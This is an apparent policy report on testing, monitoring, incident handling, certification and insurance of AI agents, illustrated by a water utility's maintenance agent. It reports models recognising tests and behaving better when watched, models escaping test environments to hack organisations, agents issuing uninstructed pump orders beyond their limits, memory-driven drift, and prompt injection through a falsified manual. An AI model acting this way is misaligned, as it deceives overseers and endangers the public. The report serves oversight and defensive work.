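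Pérez-Acle also concludes that requirements should describe something the agent visibly does. For example, a finite record is enough to check whether an agent "attaches a sensor reading less than a day old before the order goes to a crew", but not whether it "never orders a needless repair". Analysing the code couldn't settle the second requirement either, because the answer depends on whether the part is worn.

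### When a model recognises a test

A test can also mislead because a model may behave differently when it is being tested. Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised that it was in a test. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, found signs of such recognition in 41.1% of samples from a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at high reasoning effort. Mowshowitz (November 2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, writes that OpenAI's system card for the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reports more such signs.

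The 41.1% measures only recognition of tests, not any improvement in behaviour. To see how much recognition could matter, suppose an agent recognises a share *r* of test tasks and never fails on those, but fails on the rest at its real rate, *f*. The test will then show a failure rate of (1 − *r*) × *f*. If the real rate is 1% and *r* is 41.1%, the test shows 0.59%, which is wrong but still informative. If *r* is 99%, it shows 0.01%, and the utility would think the agent a hundred times safer than it is. The true *r* may be higher than the measured one, because a model can recognise a test without giving any sign.

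Buyers should read a perfect test score with caution. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time. But six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company added that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should weigh it alongside the findings on test recognition.

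The utility can't see inside the model, but it can compare the agent's results in testing with its results in use. If the agent got 0.5% of orders wrong in testing and crews find that 2% are wrong in practice, the test was too favourable. The model may have detected that it was being tested, or the test may have included too few old pumps. The utility should stop relying on the 0.5% figure while it looks for the cause.

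### What to monitor, and who can see it

CAISI held three workshops in April and May 2025 to find out how organisations make such comparisons. More than ten federal agencies and about 200 outside experts took part. Rao and colleagues combined their comments with a review of 87 papers and sorted the results into six categories of monitoring. The last two columns of the table below apply these categories to the utility.

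| Category | Question | What the utility could measure | Who has the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Orders that turn out to be wrong | Maintenance crews |
| Operational | Is the service consistent? | Hours without a sensor feed, orders with no complete record | IT department |
| Human factors | Is the system clear and useful to people? | Time that engineers spend on each approval | Engineers |
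| Security | Does it withstand attack and misuse? | Unexpected changes to manuals, orders that safeguards rejected | IT department and suppliers |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws, standards and directives? | Orders that conflict with safety regulations | Compliance staff |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it have wide effects on people? | Interruptions to the water supply, changes in crews' work | Customers and crews |

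No single party has all this evidence. The utility can see the pumps, which the vendor can't, but it doesn't know when the vendor changes the model. Rao and colleagues found that developers, hosting companies and providers also each have partial information, and that privacy law or contracts may stop them from sharing logs. They list who should do the monitoring as an open question. The utility can settle this for itself in the purchase contract by requiring the vendor to report every model change and agreeing to report failures in return.

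Many of the gaps that participants described would affect the utility directly:

- *Methods.* No trusted guidelines say what to monitor or how, and few organisations know which commercial tools work.
- *Baselines.* Organisations often have no record of normal performance, so they can't tell when it has changed.
- *Correct answers.* Evidence of whether an output was right may arrive late, cost a lot or never arrive.
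- *Drift.* The data that an agent receives can change gradually, and its performance can fall without any single obvious failure.
- *Logs.* Records are often scattered across several systems.
- *Deception.* A model that behaves differently under observation can mislead a monitor as well as a test.

Participants also complained about cost, a shortage of qualified staff and competitive pressure to release products quickly. The workshops show what practitioners find difficult, but not how often monitoring fails. Participants talked about human factors proportionally more than the research papers did, and Rao and colleagues think this may mean that researchers have neglected the subject. For the utility, the relevant human factor is whether engineers still read what they approve.

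### Thresholds for the utility's agent

Some workshop participants wanted "deviation thresholds", levels of departure from the baseline that would trigger a review. Rao and colleagues propose no numbers, and a general report could hardly do so, because the right threshold depends on the consequences of a false alarm and the harm a delay would do.

Suppose crews normally find that 2% of the agent's orders are wrong, or four of the 200 in an average week. Some weeks will be worse by chance. If errors are independent, three possible alarm levels would perform as follows:

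| Wrong orders in a week that trigger a review | False alarms while the rate stays at 2% | Chance of an alarm each week if the rate is 4% | Chance if it is 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | About one every 20 weeks | 55% | 99% |
| 10 | About one every 2.6 years | 28% | 96% |
| 12 | About one every 24 years | 11% | 88% |

If a review takes an engineer an afternoon, eight is the best of these levels. The utility would waste two or three afternoons a year and usually notice a doubled error rate within two weeks. If a review means suspending the agent, ten might be better. Real errors often come in clusters, so false alarms would be somewhat more common than in the table. A cluster such as the forty orders for needless seals would set off the alarm at any of the three levels.

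A weekly count of wrong orders is poor at catching a slow decline. Over a quarter, the agent issues about 2,600 orders, and at a 2% error rate the utility should expect 52 wrong ones, give or take about 14. If the rate rose to 3%, it should expect 78. The utility would probably miss this increase in any one week but see it clearly in the quarterly total.

All these figures depend on crews reporting what they find. Participants in the CAISI workshops warned that people ignore pop-up surveys, or answer them only when they are unhappy. The utility could instead add a compulsory question, "Was the fault there?", to the form that closes a job. Some technicians will tick "yes" from habit, so an engineer should also examine a few randomly chosen replaced parts each week.

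The risk profile already lists deliberate changes that require a new version, such as a new model or tool. Monitoring can reveal that an entry has become false even though nobody decided to change anything. The utility might set these thresholds, which are again invented:

| Signal | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Orders that crews report as wrong | 8 in a week or 67 in a quarter | An engineer looks for a common cause |
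| Error rate in use compared with the test result | More than double over a quarter | The utility withdraws the test result from the profile and repeats the test with recent jobs |
| Approvals that an engineer gives in under ten seconds | More than half in a month | The utility stops counting approval as a safeguard and writes a new profile |
| Orders for pump models that the tests left out | More than 5% in a month | The utility tests those models and writes a new profile |
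| Order that shuts down the wrong pump | One | The duty manager halts the agent's orders |

One case is enough to meet the last threshold, without a statistical test, because waiting for a second could leave a district without water. The utility should also decide beforehand who can restart the agent, since the manager who depends on its output will be under pressure to restart it quickly.

### What counts as an incident

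Once the duty manager has halted the agent, the utility has to classify the event. In their October guidance, NIST, NSA and CISA define a "control incident" as one in which an agent, without instruction, does something significant that breaches the limits its operator set on its task or undermines human oversight. A "near-miss" is an event that stopped short of this but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. The limits can be implicit, and the action doesn't have to involve computers. The agencies give unauthorised control of physical equipment and unauthorised payments as examples.

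The word "uninstructed" excludes a lot. If an attacker directs the agent, the agencies treat the action as instructed, so hijacking is not primarily a control incident. Applied to the utility, the definition gives these results:

| Event | Control incident? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent orders a technician to throttle a pump, nobody having told it to, and the technician does so | Yes | The agent may only propose settings |
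| An operator stops the same order before it reaches the crew | At least a near-miss | The safeguard worked, but the agent had already overstepped |
| A false sentence that an attacker added to a manual leads to forty needless seal orders | Not primarily | The attacker directed the agent |
| A loose sensor leads to a needless bearing repair | No | The agent stayed within its limits |

Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reports that the agencies issued the guidance after a summer in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations. Many of the companies' own researchers thought that hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes might have happened. A definition that isolates uninstructed behaviour is useful for studying such cases, because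 they need a different remedy from outside attacks. However, a utility that handled only control incidents would have no procedure for the altered manual.

NIST's wider work on incidents fills part of this gap. NIST held a workshop on 14 May 2026 with more than 400 participants and published the results in November as IR 8621. According to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the report covers cyberattacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. According to *AI Incident Management*, a set of NIST slides from the workshop, NIST plans two separate projects. It would update its existing cybersecurity practices to deal with attacks, and write new recommendations for misuse and malfunction, focused mostly on national security and public safety. The altered manual belongs with the attacks. The needless bearing repair probably did too little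 harm to be covered by either project, so the utility's own weekly count remains the best way to catch it.

### From preparation to reporting

The October guidance groups its ten practices into five stages, which the utility could apply to the throttled pump as follows:

| Stage | Practices | At the utility |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Set up technical controls; make staff and the organisation ready | Write a severity scale and rehearse a night-time halt, including telephoning the crews |
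| Detect | Monitor for unexpected activity; check and protect the monitoring itself | Search work orders for pump settings, and insert a harmless false order to see whether anyone notices |
| Respond | Collect, keep and analyse evidence; stop the unwanted activity | Save the order, its records and the manual, then cancel any similar orders |
| Recover | Verify and strengthen the safeguards before work resumes | Confirm that the approval rule now catches such orders |
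| Report | Coordinate with affected parties; notify government; share information publicly | Tell the technician, customers, vendor and authorities what happened |

The utility will use its own severity scale, because the agencies advise organisations to score incidents and near-misses but leave a scoring system for future work. Until they produce one, a "severity 2" event at one utility could be a "severity 4" at another, and nobody could usefully combine their reports.

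Chris Painter, president of the evaluation group METR, told Congress in October that leading AI companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to watch models during testing, because there is too much data for people to read. Johnson reports that the agencies caution against depending on AI systems alone. The utility has only 200 orders a week, so a planner can read every order that mentions a shutdown and a sample of the rest.

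According to Johnson, the agencies also want executives to hear about the risks and then be personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project. At the utility, that executive would be the operations director, who has already accepted the agent's remaining risk in writing.

How companies should divide this work is less settled. The IR 8621 report calls for clearer responsibilities among developers, deployers and users, better evidence collection, and more sharing of incident information. It also calls for an update to SP 800-61, NIST's general guide to responding to cybersecurity incidents, which NIST (2025) had revised only a year before the workshop. For now, no standard determines whether the vendor or the utility should investigate first if the agent orders a technician to throttle a pump, so their contract should specify this.

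Sharing incident reports is the weakest part of the system. Rao and colleagues cite research that found that no central body receives reports of AI flaws and that each incident database uses its own criteria. Workshop participants added that the databases depend heavily on news coverage and that companies have little incentive to report. If an agent throttled a utility's pump but did no lasting damage, the incident would never make the news. A neighbouring utility running the same agent would then learn about it only if the vendor passed on a report that reflects badly on its own product.

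### People outside the organisation

The people an agent harms may have no contract with anyone who runs it. Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the October guidance leaves them dangerously exposed.

The criticism is partly fair. The guidance does address outsiders, advising organisations to set up a channel for affected third parties to report incidents and to coordinate with them afterwards. But the practices are voluntary, so an outsider who gets no warning or answer has no claim under them. Over the summer, the escaped models hacked the systems of companies that had not agreed to take part in any test.

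People harmed by an agent are also badly placed to report it. A household that loses its water can't tell whether a pipe burst or an agent ordered the wrong pump off, and all the evidence is in the utility's records. Rao and colleagues cite a related warning that people may not report harm if they don't know they can or if reporting is too much trouble. The utility should therefore contact affected customers to tell them that an agent issued the order, and keep the records until the time limit for legal claims has passed.

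## Independent assessment and certification

A household cannot inspect the utility's records, and the utility cannot inspect most of the vendor's. Both have to rely on somebody else's check of the agent, so they need to know who did it and what that party stood to gain from the result.

### Who checks the agent, and who checks the assessor

Conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that something meets a standard, can be as simple as a self-declaration, in which the vendor tests its own agent and states that it meets the standard. The vendor knows the product best and can test every version, but it loses sales if it reports a serious fault.

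In a customer audit, the utility's staff or contractors examine the vendor's records and test the agent. They have good reason to be thorough, because the utility will pay for any needless repairs. But few utilities employ anyone who knows how to hijack an agent, and a vendor with 300 customers would have to host 300 audits.

In third-party certification, an organisation that neither makes nor buys the agent assesses it and issues a certificate that all the vendor's customers can use. The vendor normally chooses and pays the certifier, so a strict certifier can lose business to a lenient one.

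An accreditation body checks the certifier by examining its procedures, staff qualifications and safeguards against conflicts of interest, and by watching some of its assessors at work. It returns periodically to reassess the certifier. In the European Union, each country has one national accreditation body, which may not compete with the certifiers it checks. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) traces the legal basis for this system to a 2008 regulation.

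Accreditation applies only to a stated scope, so a certifier accredited to audit management systems has not shown that it can test an agent. Accreditation also works best when the accreditation body can check an assessor's results against a known answer. It can send a calibration laboratory a weight of known mass and check the laboratory's measurement, but there is no accepted equivalent for testers of agents. One could be an agent with deliberately planted faults, like those that Tuan and Sanyal used to compare ways of writing tests. The accreditation body would count how many faults each certifier found.

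### What a certificate should name

A certificate should describe what the assessor examined precisely enough for a buyer to tell whether the vendor is selling the same thing. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, for example, names an organisation and the scope of its management system. A certificate for the utility's agent would need the following entries, which are invented.

| Entry | Certificate for the utility's agent | What could happen without it |
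|---|---|---|
| Version | Maintenance agent 3.2, with the exact model version and prompt | The vendor uses the certificate to sell a newer model |
| Configuration | Four named tools, no write access to pump controls, work-order checks switched on | A buyer switches off the checks and still relies on the certificate |
| Permitted use | Planning inspections and repairs at stations with a standby pump | A neighbouring utility uses the agent at stations with only one pump |
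| Tests | 3,100 ordinary jobs, and 200 attempts to cause each of 20 harmful outcomes, with all results | Nobody can tell a thorough assessment from an afternoon's work |
| Assessor | The certifier, its scope of accreditation and who paid it | A buyer mistakes the vendor's own laboratory for an outside one |
| Date | Tests finished on 1 December 2026 | Old attacks pass for current ones |
| Expiry | 1 June 2027, or earlier if the model, prompt or tools change | The certificate outlives the system that the assessor tested |

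The certifier should match the amount of retesting to the size of a change to the agent, as the owner of a risk profile should, because ending the certificate at every small change would be too strict. It should also keep a public register of certificates, since a vendor can leave a withdrawn certificate on its website for months.

### How a European standard gains legal force

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems in general terms. Such a system must be accurate and robust to an appropriate degree, for example, and people must be able to oversee it. European standards are supposed to supply the detail, and each goes through several stages:

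1. The European Commission asks the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for a standard. It made its first request for the AI Act in May 2023 and issued an updated one, numbered M/613, in June 2025.
2. A joint committee, JTC 21, writes the draft. More than 1,000 experts have contributed to its work. The Commission sends observers but does no drafting, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.
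3. National standards organisations comment and vote on the draft in a public enquiry. Normally they vote again on the final text.
4. CEN and CENELEC publish the standard.
5. The Commission lists it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a company following the standard meets the requirements it covers.

The presumption shifts the burden of argument: if a vendor follows a listed standard, an authority with doubts has to show what is wrong.

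Only one of the standards, EN 18286, had completed these stages by October 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July, and according to Digital Policy Alert, it took legal effect on 14 October, when the Commission's decision appeared in the Official Journal. The standard covers the quality management system of an organisation that provides AI systems. It can support a presumption that the vendor has proper procedures for monitoring its agent after sale and reporting serious incidents, but not a presumption that the agent picks the right pump.

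The standards that bear more directly on an agent's behaviour are still drafts, which the prefix "prEN" indicates:

| Document | Subject | Articles of the AI Act | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management system | 17 | In legal effect since 14 October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | 9 | In development |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | 12 to 14 | In development |
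| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | 15 | In development |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | 15 | In development |

These statuses come from European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, a timeline updated on 21 October 2026. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité also lists the risk management and oversight drafts as under development. The German standards body, DIN (2026), marks its June edition of the risk management draft as "Withdrawn", but this label applies to the German edition and does not show that CEN and CENELEC have dropped the project.

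### What the drafts would ask of an agent

The drafts other than EN 18286 were confidential when Nannini and colleagues wrote their paper in April 2026. They therefore inferred much of the standards' required content from the Act, and the final texts may differ.

The risk management standard would require a provider to consider how autonomous its system is. The utility's vendor would need to specify which actions the agent takes alone and which need a person, and assess the risk of each arrangement.

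Nannini and colleagues argue that instructions alone are not enough to oversee a language model. The model was trained on many accounts of people and organisations evading supervision, and its later training may have rewarded it for doing the same. Oversight therefore has to include limits that the model cannot change. Reviewing actions afterwards may also be inadequate if they are irreversible and the remaining risk is unacceptable. At the utility, someone would have to be able to stop a dangerous order before the crew carried it out.

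The accuracy and robustness standard would cover performance measures and test methods. It would depend on research that is still immature. Nannini and colleagues find almost no validated ways to evaluate systems of several agents. For both cybersecurity and oversight, they want the software around the model to enforce the limits.

The standards also depend on one another. A vendor following EN 18286 has to identify every requirement that applies to its system and choose a way of meeting each one. Without the other standards, the vendor has to devise and defend most of those methods itself.

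### The cost of finishing the standards quickly

CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes the "exceptional and temporary" measure they took in response. If the national members approve a draft in the public enquiry, the two bodies can publish it without a final vote and leave the comments they received for the next version. According to Nannini and colleagues, the measure applies to the six most delayed drafts, with the aim of finishing them by the end of 2026.

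Reviewers could therefore point out a serious fault in a draft and still see it published. If the Commission then listed the standard, authorities would have to presume that companies following the faulty text complied with the law. The Commission can prevent this by refusing to list the standard, but that would bring back the delay. The risk management draft alone had received more than 400 requests for reconsideration by the spring.

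Outsiders also find it hard to see how the committees settle such disputes. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the European Commission for more openness (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The Commission oversees the process but does not write the standards.

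The delays have already changed the law. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, gives missing standards and the slow creation of national authorities as reasons for postponing the rules on high-risk systems. Older accounts of the Act give 2 August 2026 as the main date for these rules. The dates now in force are:

- *2 December 2027* for systems used in the sensitive areas that the Act lists in its Annex III, such as recruitment and critical infrastructure
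- *2 August 2028* for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices

### Whether an outsider would assess the utility's agent

If the utility were in Europe, its vendor would first have to work out whether the agent is high-risk. The EU AI Act has no separate category for agents and classifies a system by its use, so two agents running identical software could be classified differently. Nannini and colleagues contrast an agent that screens job applications, which is high-risk, with one that summarises meetings, which is subject only to transparency duties.

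Annex III includes safety components used in supplying water. The July amendment narrowed the meaning of "safety component" by stating that a component has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. The introduction to the amendment excludes systems that serve only to optimise performance, automate work or make a service more efficient. The vendor could argue that planning repairs falls under this exclusion, and it has some control over the outcome because, as the provider, it defines the system's intended purpose.

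However, the definition also includes any component whose failure "endangers the health and safety of persons or property". A false order that shuts down a station's only pump could do that. The agent's classification might therefore depend on the stations it serves and on whether another system would stop such an order.

Even if the agent is high-risk, the vendor would probably assess it without outside help. Under the Act, some assessments are done by notified bodies, which are outside assessors designated by a national authority. Among the uses in Annex III, they currently assess only biometric systems, such as face recognition. The compulsory European process for the water utility's agent would therefore end in a self-declaration, which the authorities could inspect later. The CE mark shows that a provider declares conformity with EU law, so a buyer can't infer from the mark alone that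 an independent tester has attacked the agent.

Where notified bodies take part, they need several kinds of expertise. The July amendment introduces three sets of codes for what each body may assess: one for AI in regulated products, one for biometric systems and one for the underlying technology. This should prevent an expert in medical scanners from certifying a language model without knowing how such models fail. But under certain conditions, the amendment also lets existing notified bodies for some products assess high-risk AI in those products for 18 months before they obtain a designation under the AI Act.

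### When the agent changes after its assessment

European product law is designed for products that a manufacturer finishes and assesses before putting them on the market. If somebody later makes a "substantial modification", the product needs a new assessment. Under the AI Act, a change is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the intended purpose.

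Nannini and colleagues apply this definition to three ways in which an agent's behaviour can change:

- *Expected adaptation.* The agent chooses a different tool from a documented list or looks up a new document. This is not a modification if the provider foresaw, tested and documented it.
- *Continued learning.* The provider lets the model keep training on data from its use. This may be a substantial modification if the first assessment did not cover it.
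- *Emergent drift.* The agent combines its tools in a way nobody expected, or stored memories gradually alter what it does. There may be no particular day on which anyone changed it.

Drift is the hardest kind of change to fit into the law. The Commission's guide to EU product rules treats a software change as substantial if it meets three conditions: it alters the product's functions or performance in an unforeseen way, it changes the hazard or raises the risk, and the modified product then goes on the market or into service. This test works for a software update with a release date, but it doesn't work well for an agent that now postpones most inspections at one depot because its memory from the past six months shows that planners there never object.

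Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent whose drift nobody can trace cannot satisfy the Act. The provider must be able to show that the agent still behaves as it did when assessed, which it cannot do without a way to detect changes. The reasoning is sound, but it applies only to untraceable drift. A vendor can fix the model version, limit what the agent remembers, and save regular copies of its tools, memory and rules. It can then compare the agent's behaviour with a baseline and reassess the agent if the difference exceeds a threshold, as Nannini and colleagues recommend. They described their conclusion as the current legal position in April, before the EU postponed the relevant duties.

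The utility can take on the provider's duties by accident. Under the Act, anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system or gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose becomes its provider. If the utility added a tool that let the agent change pump settings, it might have to produce the technical documentation and complete the conformity assessment itself, even though it knows little about how the vendor built the agent.

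A company that sells a general platform for building agents cannot know what its customers will do with it. Nannini and colleagues suggest that the company either restrict the permitted uses, in both its contracts and its software, or design for the foreseeable use with the strictest requirements. Restricting the uses is cheaper and would also give a certifier a defined set of uses to assess.

Under the July amendment, a provider that lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the new rules apply can keep selling the same type and model without certification until it significantly changes the design. This would give an agent vendor a reason to release its agent before December 2027 and to describe every later update as minor. Replacing the language model should count as a significant change because it makes earlier test results unreliable, but the amendment's explanation of the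 rule does not mention language models.

### AIUC-1, a private certificate for agents

A private scheme, AIUC-1, comes closer to what the utility needs because its assessors test the agent itself. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also arranges insurance, published the standard in mid-2025. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026) describes how the scheme works. Mindgard sells AI testing tools, so it benefits when companies seek a certificate that requires such tests.

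The standard's requirements, some compulsory and some optional, fall into six domains:

| Domain | What it covers | Example at the utility | Are attack tests compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | Leaks and misuse of data | The agent reveals which stations have no standby | No |
| Security | Attacks on the agent and its tools | A false sentence in a manual | Yes |
| Safety | Harmful outputs and actions | An order to throttle a pump by hand | Yes |
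| Reliability | Mistakes, inconsistency and failure under load | An order for the wrong pump | Yes |
| Accountability | Identity, permissions, records and human approval | An order that nobody can trace | No |
| Society | Bias and wider effects on other people | Slower repairs in one district | No |

A company seeking certification hires an auditor that AIUC has accredited. The auditor reviews evidence for all six domains and is responsible for testing the agent in the three where attacks are compulsory. Software runs more than 5,000 scenarios, which include hidden instructions, misuse of tools and attempts to extract data. Human testers then try attacks that a script would miss, such as misleading the agent over several steps. The company can pass if the agent withstands the attacks, or if the company fixes the weaknesses and the agent passes a retest.

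A certificate lasts 12 months, but the company must pass technical tests every quarter to keep it. AIUC also revises the standard quarterly. In January 2026 it changed dozens of requirements and added many for voice agents. ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, was the first company to obtain the certificate, and Schellman was the first accredited auditor.

Quarterly testing is better than an annual review of documents, but it can still miss most versions of a product. If a vendor updates its agent every month and each test comes just after an update, customers run an untested version for two months out of three. The utility would need either an extra test after each update or the right to keep using the last version that passed.

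The 5,000 scenarios also provide less evidence than 5,000 independent tests would, because, as Mindgard explains, they include many variants of the same attack. Suppose there were 100 attacks with 50 variants each, and results for variants of the same attack had a correlation of 0.5. The usual correction divides the total by 1 + (50 − 1) × 0.5, or 25.5, leaving the equivalent of about 196 independent tests. The utility would learn more by asking how many distinct attacks used a maintenance manual.

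AIUC leaves the details of testing to the auditor and the company, so two certificates may be based on different tests. This flexibility is reasonable because a voice agent and a maintenance agent face different dangers, but a buyer needs the test report as well as the certificate. Mindgard also found no published procedure for a company that fails a quarterly test. If the utility's contract requires certification, it should specify whether the agent must stop work while the vendor fixes the problem.

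### What insurers gain from measuring risk

Insurance can reward a vendor or a utility for reducing risk before anybody gets hurt. An insurer has a financial reason to distinguish dangerous agents from safe ones, because it loses money if it charges too little for a dangerous agent and loses the customer if it charges too much for a safe one. It can offer a lower premium for safeguards that work.

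*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) argues for such a market. Trout works for AIUC, and the paper's more than 30 authors include AIUC's founders, staff of insurance companies, academics, and employees of OpenAI and Anthropic. They report that insurers already carry much of the risk from agents without having priced it. Many general policies neither include nor exclude losses that an agent causes, which is known as silent coverage. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at the Lloyd's insurance market thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but only one in five businesses in another survey said they had a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

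Insurers usually set prices based on past claims. This works for house fires because next year's houses will resemble last year's, but agents change too quickly for old claims to be a good guide. Trout and colleagues propose using test results instead. An insurer would ask for performance tests and simulated attacks, consider which standards an auditor had checked the agent against, and adjust the premium for the agent's permissions and safeguards. They also call for detailed standards for agents and accredited auditors.

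Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers founded in 1894 to deal with the new hazards of electricity, is a precedent for insurers paying for useful safety testing. However, a laboratory could test a lamp and expect the next one from the same factory to behave in the same way for years. An AI agent's behaviour can change, so its insurer would have to keep paying for tests.

An insurer also has reason to measure only the losses it might have to pay. If the utility's policy has a limit of $5 million and a burst main causes $20 million of damage, the other $15 million does not affect the insurer's calculation. Losses that the policy excludes do not affect it either. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude some losses that could affect many customers at once, such as those from a failure at the underlying model's supplier. Three suppliers account for more than 80% of deployments, so one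 faulty model could produce thousands of claims on the same day.

The exclusion makes sense for the insurer, but it removes the insurer's incentive to investigate one of the utility's more serious risks. For the most extreme losses, including the collapse of critical infrastructure, Trout and colleagues recommend special arrangements such as catastrophe bonds and government support. An ordinary policy gives the utility little reason to believe anyone has examined those risks.

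### When one company sells the standard and the cover

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors and arranges insurance at prices based on the same standard. Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity specialist at the SANS Institute, compares this with credit rating agencies, which charged the companies they rated and gave many of them inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Zack Korman, a security researcher, argues that combining these roles creates a conflict of interest at every stage, however AIUC organises the insurance.

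AIUC's founders reject the comparison with rating agencies, which they say had no financial stake in the bonds they rated. AIUC earns less when insured agents cause losses, so they argue that lowering its standard to attract customers would lead to more claims and reduce its income.

The strength of this argument depends on how much AIUC would lose. According to Mindgard, AIUC is not a licensed insurer. It designs the policies, sets the prices and earns commission, part of which may depend on keeping claims low. A licensed insurer pays the claims, and Beazley is one of the insurers named as a partner.

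For example, suppose a vendor pays a $100,000 premium to insure an agent that has a 10% chance of causing a $1 million claim in a year. The company arranging the policy keeps $20,000 and receives a $5,000 bonus from the insurer if there is no claim, so it earns an average of $24,500. The insurer receives the other $80,000 but pays an average of $100,000 in claims and $4,500 in bonuses, so it loses an average of $24,500. The arranging company therefore gains from a policy that the insurer should have refused.

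The insurer would eventually notice and end the partnership, so the founders' argument has some force. But one such policy has a 59% chance of going five years without a claim, while ten have a 65% chance of producing at least one claim in the first year. AIUC's incentive to be strict should therefore grow as it covers more agents, and is weakest while the business is new and needs customers.

None of this shows that AIUC has lowered its standard. Security executives from more than 100 large companies contributed to it, and many of them would have to rely on the certificates. To reduce the conflict, an independent body could accredit the auditors, the insurer that pays the claims could commission its own tests of a few certified agents, and AIUC could publish how often certified agents lead to claims. Until then, the utility should treat a certificate from the scheme as useful evidence and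 ask to see the results behind it.

### The independence of CAISSI

A government laboratory has no certificates or insurance to sell, so it could be a useful check on private assessors. In the United States, CAISI is the obvious candidate, but its independence is now in dispute. In an Associated Press report of 8 November, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), two former officials said that CAISI officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. The two spoke anonymously to protect current staff.

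Critics worry that the White House could politicise decisions on matters such as cybersecurity and biological weapons, and that somebody could alter or tone down the centre's findings to please the AI industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a research and policy organisation, argued for putting nonpartisan or bipartisan experts in charge. Supporters expect closer contact with the president to give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISSI, but pointed to the president's new Super Intelligence Force and to a report on risks that he has commissioned from his science advisers.

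The report describes an institution in a weak position to resist pressure, though it does not establish that anyone has changed a finding. CAISSI has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, the next resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now also CAISSI's acting director.

For a buyer, the most serious problem is that CAISSI has stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular systems perform. In August, members of Congress began asking why. The centre still advises companies, and it helped write the incident guidance in October, but advice on handling incidents does not help a buyer choose between two models. Outsiders also cannot check unpublished test results. A rule requiring publication by a fixed date would protect the centre's independence better than a change in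 its reporting line, because any interference would have to happen before a publicly known deadline.

The administration may also give the industry a larger role in supervising itself. In September, President Trump asked leading AI companies to undertake "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary agreement, but according to ABC News the administration has not explained how it will monitor them. Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. Such a body would have technical knowledge that a centre with $10 million a year can hardly match. But its members would be writing rules for their own products, so it would need assessors that members could not dismiss.

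### Access and publication for outside evaluators

An outside evaluator invited by a developer faces similar pressure, because the developer can decline to invite it again. Its independence depends largely on the terms it accepts before testing starts.

An evaluator's access determines what it can find. An evaluator that can use only the finished product may see that an attack failed without knowing whether the model resisted it or a filter blocked it. A utility that might run the model without that filter would want to know which. The evaluator also needs enough time and attempts, and the freedom to choose tests that the developer did not suggest.

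Publication is harder to settle because both sides have legitimate concerns. A developer may want to withhold the wording of an attack that still works, customers' data or details of how it built the model. It may also need a few weeks to repair a fault before attackers read about it. The evaluator has to worry that a developer who can delete passages could make a critical report favourable, and that a delay could last until customers have bought the product.

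The utility will face both concerns if it hires an evaluator to test its vendor's agent. The contract could let the vendor remove specified kinds of secret from the report, as long as the report marks each deletion and the evaluator may say whether the missing material would change its conclusion. It could allow 30 days for repairs, after which the evaluator may publish without the vendor's consent. The utility should pay the fee whatever the result and accept the same terms for findings about its own mistakes, such as an engineer who approves every order without reading it.

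## AI agents in critical infrastructure

The utility's agent is allowed to propose pump settings but not to change them. The utility's managers will eventually have a reason to relax that rule, because an agent that adjusted the pumps itself could save electricity and respond at night without waking an operator. If they did, the agent would become part of the utility's operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor or control physical equipment.

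### What changes when an agent can affect equipment

An IT department can usually switch off a misbehaving office program and cause only inconvenience, but switching off a water pump may cut off a hospital's supply. Low pressure can also draw dirty groundwater into leaking pipes, and changing a pump's speed too quickly can send a pressure wave along the main and burst it. Engineers therefore put people's safety and a continuous supply ahead of almost everything else, including keeping data secret.

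The equipment is also old. A pump controller can stay in service for decades, and many older ones obey any correctly formatted command without checking who sent it. If the utility gave its agent access to such a controller, the controller could not limit what the agent did, so something placed between them would have to. John Strand, who owns a security testing company, warns that operators can't easily replace many of these systems and that isolating some of them from the rest of the network would disrupt service.

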